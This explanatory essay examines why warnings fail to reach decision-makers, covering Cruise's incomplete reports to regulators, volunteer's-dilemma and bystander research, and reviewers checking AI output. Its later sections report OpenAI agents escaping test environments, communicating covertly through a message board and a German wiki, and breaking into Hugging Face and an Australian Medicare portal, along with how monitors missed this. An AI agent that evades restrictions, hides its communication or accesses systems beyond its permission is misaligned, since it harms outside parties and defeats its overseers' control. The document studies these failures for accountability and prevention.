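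The table lists the next day's events. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The DMV is California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's driverless permit. The time of the last meeting comes from Luu's detailed notes on the report. Luu writes about software companies.

| 3 October | Inside Cruise | Outside Cruise |
|---|---|---|
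| 3.45 a.m. | A director posts in a Slack channel with 77 members that the car moved on after the collision, and then says he believes the pedestrian was underneath | Officials and reporters have heard only about the collision |
| 6.00 to 6.45 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting where the dragging comes up; senior leaders then discuss it and leave the press statement unchanged | Reporters continue to hear that the car stopped immediately |
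| 10.30 a.m. | Staff have prepared an answer about why the car moved | NHTSA officials watch a video that keeps cutting out, and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging |
| 11.30 a.m. | A partly different team has prepared without discussing the dragging | DMV officials leave their briefing unaware of it |
| 1.40 p.m. | Staff send NHTSA the full video | NHTSA can now see the dragging |
| 2.37 p.m. | A paralegal who says he did not know about the dragging files the first written report | NHTSA receives an account that leaves it out |
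| 3.30 p.m. | Two of the four Cruise employees at a meeting with city officials are shocked by what the video shows | The officials see the dragging and ask about it |

Some people at Cruise did not know things their colleagues knew. The vice president who briefed the mayor's office that morning said she did not know about the dragging, and nobody had made sure that she did. The chief legal officer said he still did not know about it after the DMV meeting.

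The problem continued with the paralegal's next report. NHTSA required an update after ten days, and Cruise let him decide alone whether there was anything to add. He asked colleagues on Slack whether there were any updates, "in particular" on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there was no news of any kind, found nothing new in the incident database, and reported that there were no updates. By then *Forbes* had published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged her.

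Cruise's senior leaders had also closed the emergency channel on the evening of 3 October, dissolving the group that might have caught the mistake. Some employees suggested that a smaller group keep meeting, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody arranged it.

Cruise chose not to tell the press what it knew. Senior leaders discussed correcting the public statement but decided against it, partly because they thought an edit would damage the company's credibility. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, although senior members of the team knew by then that it had moved. The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press.

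Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff intended to disclose the dragging to regulators by playing the full video and answering questions about it. The evidence reviewed up to then did not establish that they had set out to mislead anyone. But a lack of knowledge cannot explain why they did not mention the dragging. Before the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The director who had first reported the movement attended all four of the day's briefings for officials. After the DMV meeting, according to the messages Luu transcribes, the same lawyer wrote that no regulator had "really clued in" to it. At 11.30 that morning the paralegal had sent his draft report for approval to her and to a colleague who also knew about the movement, and nobody suggested adding the movement before he filed the report.

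Cruise later admitted to more than its lawyers had found. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (November 2024) reported that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024).

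The admission concerns the written report, and the press release does not identify whose intent was at issue. A company may also accept such a charge to avoid a trial. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first afternoon, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging from that agency permanently. The DMV, however, did not receive a copy until 13 October, after asking for one. The evidence therefore suggests that knowledge was not shared with the paralegal and some of the people giving briefings. It also shows that better-informed colleagues noticed that regulators had missed the most serious fact and did not tell them.

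Normalised deviance may help explain why this seemed acceptable. Cruise usually showed a video and waited for questions. When an employee later asked why the first report had left out the dragging, a company lawyer drafted a reply saying the omission was consistent with "our usual practice" of simply notifying NHTSA that a crash had occurred. NHTSA's instructions were to include details from before, during and after the crash. A habit of reporting less than the rules required could have developed as Vaughan described, but the investigation covered one accident and did not examine the earlier reports.

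### From laboratory groups to departments

The experiments had students choose a fictional candidate, and departments differ from those groups in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Colleagues often know one another, which may help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other were the most likely to name the right suspect, although strangers did best when everyone had the same clues.

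Other differences make pooling knowledge harder at work. The students sat at one table, could understand every fact, and had no reason to withhold any. A paralegal at Cruise was not in the meetings where colleagues discussed the dragging. Employees may also withhold facts because they fear for a launch date or a bonus, and a specialist's fact may mean little to someone in another department. The experiments are good evidence that people can fail to pool knowledge even under favourable conditions. They do not show how often departments fail to pool knowledge, or how much of a real failure comes from the discussion itself.

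Most of the tested remedies are meant to bring more unshared information, facts that not everyone in the group knows, into the discussion. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Longer meetings would therefore help only if people used the time to bring up information that others didn't have.

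One easy method is to ask people to recall what they know before they meet. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that this makes them more likely to mention facts that only they have. At the insurer, each person could list what they know before the meeting, and the chair could go through the lists before anyone argued for keeping or pausing the assistant. PsyBlog also reports that groups share more when their members disagree. However, the divided groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment disagreed and still missed the best candidate.

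Another method is devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the favoured option. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used it made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly towards the wrong option, which is when groups most need help.

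In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue from over 25 years of research that group members must share what they know and that the group must then process it thoroughly and without bias. OpenAI's decision went wrong at the second step, since the testers had voiced their doubts and the launch still went ahead. A list of unshared facts would have changed little, but a rule letting testers' doubts hold up a launch until someone had investigated them might have helped.

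At Cruise, better discussion might have helped the paralegal and the vice president. It would not have been enough to inform the regulators, because someone who knew about the dragging was present at every briefing. Cruise needed a rule that whoever briefs a regulator must describe everything the car did after the impact, even if nobody asks.

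## Why nobody acts when many have noticed

A problem can go unreported even when several people have seen it and agree it is serious. Suppose five claims handlers at the invented insurer have each worked out that the assistant is rejecting valid late claims. Any of them could write to the head of claims, who would stop the rejections. But writing a report means collecting examples and answering questions, and one report is enough, so each handler would rather a colleague did it.

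In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation as a game and linked it to diffusion of responsibility. In the game, adding witnesses does not necessarily make a report more likely, even if nobody is confused or callous.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose n people have noticed the problem. Each gains U if anyone reports it, and everyone who reports it loses K, which is smaller than U. Each person decides without knowing what the others will do. Someone who reports ends up with U − K. Someone who stays silent gets U if another person reports, and nothing if nobody does.

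A lone witness would report, because U − K is better than nothing. With two or more witnesses, the best choice depends on the others: silence pays if somebody else is going to report, and reporting pays if nobody else is. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no one could improve on by changing only their own. If the witnesses are all alike and have no way to agree on who should report, the natural one to examine is the equilibrium in which each stays silent with the same probability, q. The value of q follows in four steps:

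1. A person who reports gets U − K, whatever the others do.
2. A person who stays silent gets U unless the other n − 1 people all stay silent too. The probability of that is q^(n−1), so silence is worth U × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.
3. In equilibrium, the two choices must be worth the same. If reporting were worth more, everyone would report, and then each person would do better to leave it to the rest. If silence were worth more, nobody would report, and then each would do better to speak up. Setting U − K equal to U × (1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = K/U, and therefore q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1)).
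4. Nobody reports if all n people stay silent, which has the probability q^n, or (K/U)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows the results when a person who reports loses a fifth as much as each person gains from the report. The last column shows the results when that loss is a twentieth of the gain.

| People who have noticed | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports | Chance that nobody reports at the lower cost |
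|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 2% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% | 4% |

Larger groups do worse because of the third step. For any one person, the chance that all the others stay silent is always K/U, here 20 per cent, whether there are two witnesses or twenty. For nobody to report, that person must also stay silent, and in a large group they nearly always do. The chance of complete silence therefore rises towards 20 per cent as the group grows, but never reaches it. The average number of reports barely changes, staying between 1.6 and 1.7 for every group of two or more in the table.

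### Lower costs and named duties

The insurer could make reporting easier by adding a button to its claims software that forwards a suspicious file with a one-line comment. If this cut the effort of reporting from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth, the chance that all five handlers stay silent would fall from 13 to 2 per cent. If the handlers instead think management would act on a report only half the time, reporting is worth half as much to them, and the chance of silence rises from 13 to 32 per cent. Someone who fears reprisals may expect more harm than benefit from reporting, and would then stay silent even as the only witness.

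Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that there are also n equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers, but the handlers can't tell which of them it should be. The insurer can solve this by giving one handler the duty to report faults. The other four then expect her to do it and stay silent. She knows they will, so she gets U − K if she reports and nothing if she doesn't, and she reports. The chance that nobody reports falls to zero, and nobody wastes time on a duplicate report.

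This depends on the named handler being there and noticing the fault. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she is on leave or has missed it. Her colleagues still do better by staying silent, because anyone who reported would give up 0.2U for an expected gain of only 0.1U. The fault then goes unreported one time in ten, which is slightly less often than with five handlers and no named person, but more often than with two handlers and no named person. The insurer would also need to name a deputy and make sure everyone knows when the deputy is in charge.

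### How people play the game

Experiments support the theory's claim about individuals better than its claim about groups. Individuals often become less willing to volunteer as their group grows, but large groups are seldom completely silent.

Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for money. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if any member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. In groups of three with the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered, almost exactly as the theory predicts. In groups of 15, the theory predicts about 5 per cent, but 20 per cent volunteered. As a result, every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none. At the higher cost, 59 per cent of the groups of three had none. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so there is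 little evidence on very large groups.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that people volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. They explain this by adding random variation to people's choices. A few people who volunteer contrary to the theory make little difference in a pair, but a large group will probably contain at least one of them.

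The study closest to office work found no effect of group size. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired people through an online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. They then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate 30 more, and promised every member a bonus of 90 cents if anyone agreed. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The workers did respond to incentives. When the bonus depended only on their own work, 68 per cent agreed to continue, compared with 27 per cent when there was no bonus.

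Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the game predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to look selfish. In a further experiment, they told workers the extra ratings had no use beyond the payment, and team size then did make a difference. Staff who can see that a report protects customers may therefore be less likely to leave it to others than staff who see it as paperwork.

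### From the intercom to the street

Psychologists began to study the same problem in emergencies after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing, although later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané tested whether the number of witnesses could itself explain such inaction.

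In the experiment, each student sat alone in a room and joined a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later appeared to have one and begged for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know what the others were doing. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who believed there were four. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38 per cent of those who believed there were four others never did.

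These percentages describe individuals, but the victim needs only one person to act. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of n listeners helps as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each listener's own chance of helping. With their results, this is about 85 per cent for one listener, 86 for two and 84 for five. Four extra witnesses would have made the victim no safer, and help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but none of those who believed four others were listening had done so. The calculation is rough, because only 13 students were tested as lone listeners and only 13 as one of a supposed five.

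Darley and Latané suggested that witnesses share both the responsibility for helping and the blame for not helping, and that each may assume someone else is already dealing with the emergency. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. They were not indifferent, and the researchers thought they were still trying to decide whether to help. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected them. An employer would therefore learn little by asking staff whether they would report a fault that their colleagues had also seen.

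Later research confirmed that the effect exists but found that it depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The reduction was smaller in dangerous situations and when the bystanders were not strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described by The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those with someone else in the room. When he was large and threatening, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and are more certain that it is real.

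Evidence from real street conflicts is more hopeful. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed 219 security-camera recordings from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, for example by calming an aggressor or standing between the two sides. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1. On average, just under four of the 16 bystanders intervened, so the victim usually got help even though most people did nothing. The two lines of research are compatible because a larger crowd is more likely to produce at least one helper even if each person in it is less likely to help.

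The review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* goes further and concludes from such recordings that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies. That is reasonable for street fights, where everyone can see both the danger and whether somebody has stepped in. A faulty claims assistant is more like the seizure on the intercom, because any one rejection might be correct and a handler cannot see whether a colleague has already written to the head of claims. But handlers know one another, which tends to weaken the bystander effect, and they have months to act rather than minutes. With a shared list of reported faults, a handler could also check whether anyone had already reported the problem with late claims.

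### Choices that seem to make no difference

People may also stay silent because they think speaking up would change nothing. Economists call a person pivotal if the outcome depends on that person's choice. A witness is pivotal in the volunteer's dilemma only when everyone else stays silent.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied the reverse case, in which one person is enough to cause harm. They offered 252 people in Bonn 10 euros each to agree to the killing of a healthy mouse. Among those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 per cent took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest had chosen, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 per cent took it, and every group lost all its mice. The less likely people thought it was that their own choice would matter,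 the more often they agreed to the killing. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, as participants learned afterwards.)

A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took the money instead, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups of eight. When they repeated the choice, the figure hardly changed for people deciding alone but rose to about 71 per cent in the groups. Group members had at first greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would matter. They lowered their estimates after learning the first round's result, but the estimates were still far too high. In other groups, members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once one member had taken the money and destroyed the donation, about 95 per cent of those who chose later took the money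 too.

Their reasoning resembles the excuse Thompson rejected, that somebody else would have done the same. It could arise in a company where any of eight teams can connect an untested AI agent to customer data, since a cautious team may conclude that another will do so anyway. Reporting a fault is different, because one good decision can be enough to prevent harm. The experiment also paid people to allow harm, whereas an employee who stays silent usually saves only time and trouble. The effect of experience probably does carry over, since staff who have seen earlier warnings make no difference have reason to expect the same of the next one.

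### When a second checker helps

Organisations often assign two people to look for an error that might otherwise go unnoticed. Checking differs from reporting, because the checkers must first find the problem and nobody can easily tell how carefully each has looked. Social loafing is psychologists' term for the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested this in two experiments. Participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some worked alone and others shared the monitoring task with a partner. When Cymek told pairs that only the team's performance would count, each partner made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners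 expected feedback on their own performance, each checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

A drop of that size can remove most of the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80 per cent of an AI system's errors. Two such reviewers would together catch 96 per cent, provided that an error missed by one was no more likely to be missed by the other. If each catches a quarter fewer because the other is there, their individual rates fall to 60 per cent and their combined rate to 84 per cent, so the company is paying two people to do little better than one. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of error, the pair could do worse than one reviewer working alone.

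In many companies the checks happen in sequence, and the first checker may be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw its marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects were left unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working with the robot found 3.3.

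Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, spent about the same time on it and said they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues think those with the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention. If so, an insurer could not detect the problem by checking how long its reviewers keep each file open or asking them whether they take the work seriously. It could learn more by inserting known errors and counting how many each reviewer finds.

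The evidence from the robot experiment is fairly weak. It rests on 42 students and five defects, and with a stricter, two-sided test the difference would probably fall just short of statistical significance. The researchers didn't measure attention directly. The students may also have trusted the robot because it had been right for an hour, without feeling any less responsible. But the finding fits an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. People in the second position who saw that the first person made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people working alone.

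A less attentive second checker can still be worth having. The robot missed 5 of the session's 96 defects, and its human partners found about three of those. If they left its correct marks in place, fewer than 2 defects would have got through, compared with about 19 for a student working alone. The insurer would be wrong to assume that a human reviewer checking an accurate assistant's work catches as many of its errors as the same reviewer would catch alone.

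Cymek and colleagues cite research in which people loafed more when nobody could evaluate their individual work, when the task seemed unimportant, when a partner performed well and when both partners did the same thing. An AI system that is nearly always right is, by design, a partner that performs well, so its rare errors may reach reviewers who have stopped expecting them. The other conditions are easier to change. The insurer could record which reviewer approved each decision and tell reviewers how many of the known errors they caught. It could also have one reviewer compare late claims with the exceptions in the policy and another check the amounts paid.

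For a sample of files, a reviewer could decide the claim before seeing the assistant's answer, as the students who worked alone did with the circuit boards. This would take too long for a reviewer to do for thousands of claims a day, but it would give the insurer an independent second opinion on the sampled claims and an estimate of how many errors its ordinary reviews miss.

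## How a warning fails to reach someone who can act

A claims handler who decides to report one of the assistant's errors still has to get the report to the head of claims, who has the authority to stop the system. This process, called escalation, takes several steps, and a warning can stop at any of them.

| Step | What somebody has to do | How it could fail at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that something unusual has happened | Each handler sees only one or two wrong rejections a month |
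| Label | Decide what kind of problem it is | A handler files it as a customer complaint |
| Choose whom to tell | Find the person or team that deals with such problems | The handler asks the IT help desk, which confirms that the software is running |
| Meet a threshold | Show that it is serious enough to pass on | The help desk alerts managers only to faults that affect 100 files a day |
| Decide | Act on the warning, or decide not to, with the power to do either | A manager without authority over the assistant promises to mention it |

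If each step independently succeeded nine times in ten, only 59 per cent of problems would lead to a decision. Making one step perfect would raise this to 66 per cent. In practice, the steps affect one another. The label matters especially because it often determines who hears about the problem and how serious it must be before they act. Staff who receive a wrongly rejected claim as a complaint may follow their own rules by apologising, paying the customer and closing the file, but leave the fault in the assistant.

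### Organisational silence

The volunteer's dilemma explains why employees might leave it to colleagues to report a problem, but people also keep quiet about problems that nobody else is likely to report. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that this silence is often a property of the whole organisation, not just of timid individuals.

In one theory, employees' silence starts with managers who fear negative feedback. These managers tend to believe, often without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They keep decisions at the top and create few ways for criticism to reach them. Employees tell one another what happened to colleagues who spoke up, and come to agree that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. Managers then hear little criticism and may take this as a sign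 that all is well.

The 2000 article proposed a theory but did not test it. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively. The sample is small, but the answers support the idea that people can stay silent without any threat of dismissal.

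Software engineers report similar limits. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and three colleagues surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns at work, not all of them about AI, and interviewed 21. Insecure jobs and employers' incentives limited what people could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved. *It's about power* concludes that training people to recognise ethical problems is not enough if they have no power to act on them.

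Employees who stay silent because speaking up seems dangerous need a different remedy from those who stay silent because it seems pointless. An anonymous form protects an employee who fears the boss, but it does little for one who expects the boss to ignore the warning.

In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI asked employees to report possible misconduct even if they were unsure whether it qualified. According to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an automated monitor of the company's coding agents found every problem that employees had escalated, along with others that would have gone undetected. This comparison can't show whether employees missed those other problems or noticed them and kept quiet.

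### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their closed environments and exchanged messages without permission. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table tracks what people inside OpenAI knew, according to a technical report the company released in August.

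| Date | Who at OpenAI knew something | What they knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent had used an unauthorised message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were behind a security alert, and were using a message board | The responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
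| 5 to 6 July | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of them | An intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, closed the known gaps and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff who had learned of Hugging Face's announcement the day before | Hugging Face had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
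| 19 July | Security staff | A new alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They began to investigate and to stop evaluations |
| 20 July | Investigators | Stolen credentials in their files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and made its part public the next day |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May", which is true of one team. According to OpenAI, on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. At least two groups in the company had come across it by then. The on-call responders had identified it only eight days earlier, and their work was close to that of the people who handled the July incident.

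The July responders appear to have treated the problem mainly as a break-in through faulty software. They blocked the routes they had found, removed credentials and reported a flaw to the software's supplier. This would be a sensible response to most break-ins, but the evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July agents had found another way to the internet and set up a new message board. If the leaders had known that agents had been working together since May to get round restrictions, they might have asked whether it was safe to keep running the models at all. OpenAI writes that it did not yet understand the broader implications.

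The alert of 27 June got further than the sighting in May because responders investigated it and correctly traced its source. The warning then failed when the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the evaluation was not required. OpenAI's word "advised" leaves open whether they could have stopped it themselves.

Pausing is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents a serious incident is greater than the cost of the pause divided by the cost of the incident. Suppose that a day's pause costs a company $50,000 and a break-in would cost everyone affected a total of $10 million. The company should pause if there is more than one chance in 200 that this would prevent the break-in. If the person on call considers only the company's own share of the damage, say $1 million, the threshold rises to one chance in 20. Responders can therefore set the threshold too high without being careless, because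 most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. No published evidence shows how OpenAI's responders weighed the cost of pausing against the possible harm.

Nobody at OpenAI connected the company with the breach until Hugging Face had disclosed it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. The alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the events at Hugging Face. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face knew which credentials it had replaced and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

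### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to the models' behaviour and partly to weak safeguards in its testing environment. It also accepts that it handled the early warnings badly, but it says so less firmly in its technical report than in a shorter public account released the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should" instead of "could" and names weaknesses in escalation as a contributing cause. Neither account goes as far as the headline in The Next Web, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

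OpenAI also reports that it already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that with its current monitoring, the security team would have received an urgent alert more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitors for the retrospective review. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

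Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This makes it hard to learn from the incident, because the published facts fit three explanations that each call for a different remedy. The May team may have told nobody, it may have told a manager who did not pass the information on, or it may have reported the matter as a curiosity of model behaviour to people who had nothing to do with security.

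OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). This excluded the sighting in May, the alert of 27 June and the response of 5 July. The reviewers studied about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did, which provide strong evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI's managers. The record of who knew what therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself, although the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, and other advisers to check its key findings.

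Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes two critics of this arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that the conditions OpenAI set made a truly independent inquiry impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups such as METR need access from the companies they investigate, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

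Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### The German wiki and the label of misalignment

In another episode that began in May 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, as a message board for about two months. In late August, outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the safety non-profit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had not made it public (Seetharaman and Satter, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 4 September).

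After the Reuters story, OpenAI confirmed what it called the "wiki incident". Nolan reports that the company classed it as misalignment, in which a model fails to follow human intentions, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. OpenAI had told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in the report on that breach.

The label affects how people respond. When a company treats an event as a security incident, its staff normally ask who was harmed and whom they must notify. Researchers who treat the same event as misalignment may study it, adjust the training and keep the results inside the company. Both labels were accurate here, because the models had disobeyed their developers and taken over part of someone else's website. The site's moderator had begun deleting the agents' pages in June.

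The label can also affect legal deadlines. Nolan writes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days in the worst cases. However, the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed do not cover an event of this kind, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived.

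Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that investigators at OpenAI who tried to widen the inquiry into such activity met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. If the four are right, this is closer to organisational silence than anything in the Hugging Face record, because staff had recognised a problem and others discouraged them from pursuing it. But the accounts are anonymous, and lawyers can have legitimate reasons to limit an inquiry's scope.

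The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* concludes that automated detection failed entirely, on weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took to mean that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, somebody at the company knew while the activity was still going on, but nobody outside knows how they found out. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. In a later Reuters story, Satter quoted OpenAI's statement that its practices for disclosing misalignment "need to expand".

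### The late notice to Australia

Even when a company decides to tell the victim, the warning has to pass through a second organisation. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier given the date of the breach as 18 July.)

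| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check of its inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
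| 19 September | Word has reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials | 92 |

For up to 54 days, the delay seems to have happened because nobody noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed what it described as billions of agent runs, and Australia's security agencies had not detected it. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the security team had the incident on record. Staff would have needed some time to check the facts, but they could have warned the agency that an investigation was under way.

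OpenAI sent its message to an address for tip-offs from the public and presented it as a notice of a "security vulnerability". The email explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, but its subject and destination resembled those of the reports that outside researchers routinely send about weaknesses in websites. Services Australia's staff treated it much like one of those reports, first checking that the weakness was real. On 14 September their head of information security told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". That term describes a flaw to repair and doesn't convey that an AI agent had already entered a government system without anyone asking it to, which was a matter for ministers.

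Albanese complained about both the delay and the choice of a generic address, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He made the breach public on 24 September. His government said a technical briefing two days earlier had first given it confidence about what the agent had done. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. The agency could also have moved faster. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and then a weekend passed before staff began to test the claim.

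### A central response team and a rule for pausing

OpenAI's remedy is to bring security, safety and alignment staff into one incident process. It writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and so may need several kinds of specialist at once. The new protocol is meant to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, approve its restart or decide whether to notify outsiders. It covers problems that employees notice as well as automated alerts.

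The company also now expects responders to pause the activity behind its monitors' most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the activity was real but let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, that confirmation would have been a reason to pause, but it is unclear whether the rule would have applied, since the June alert came from a general security tool and might not have ranked among the most severe.

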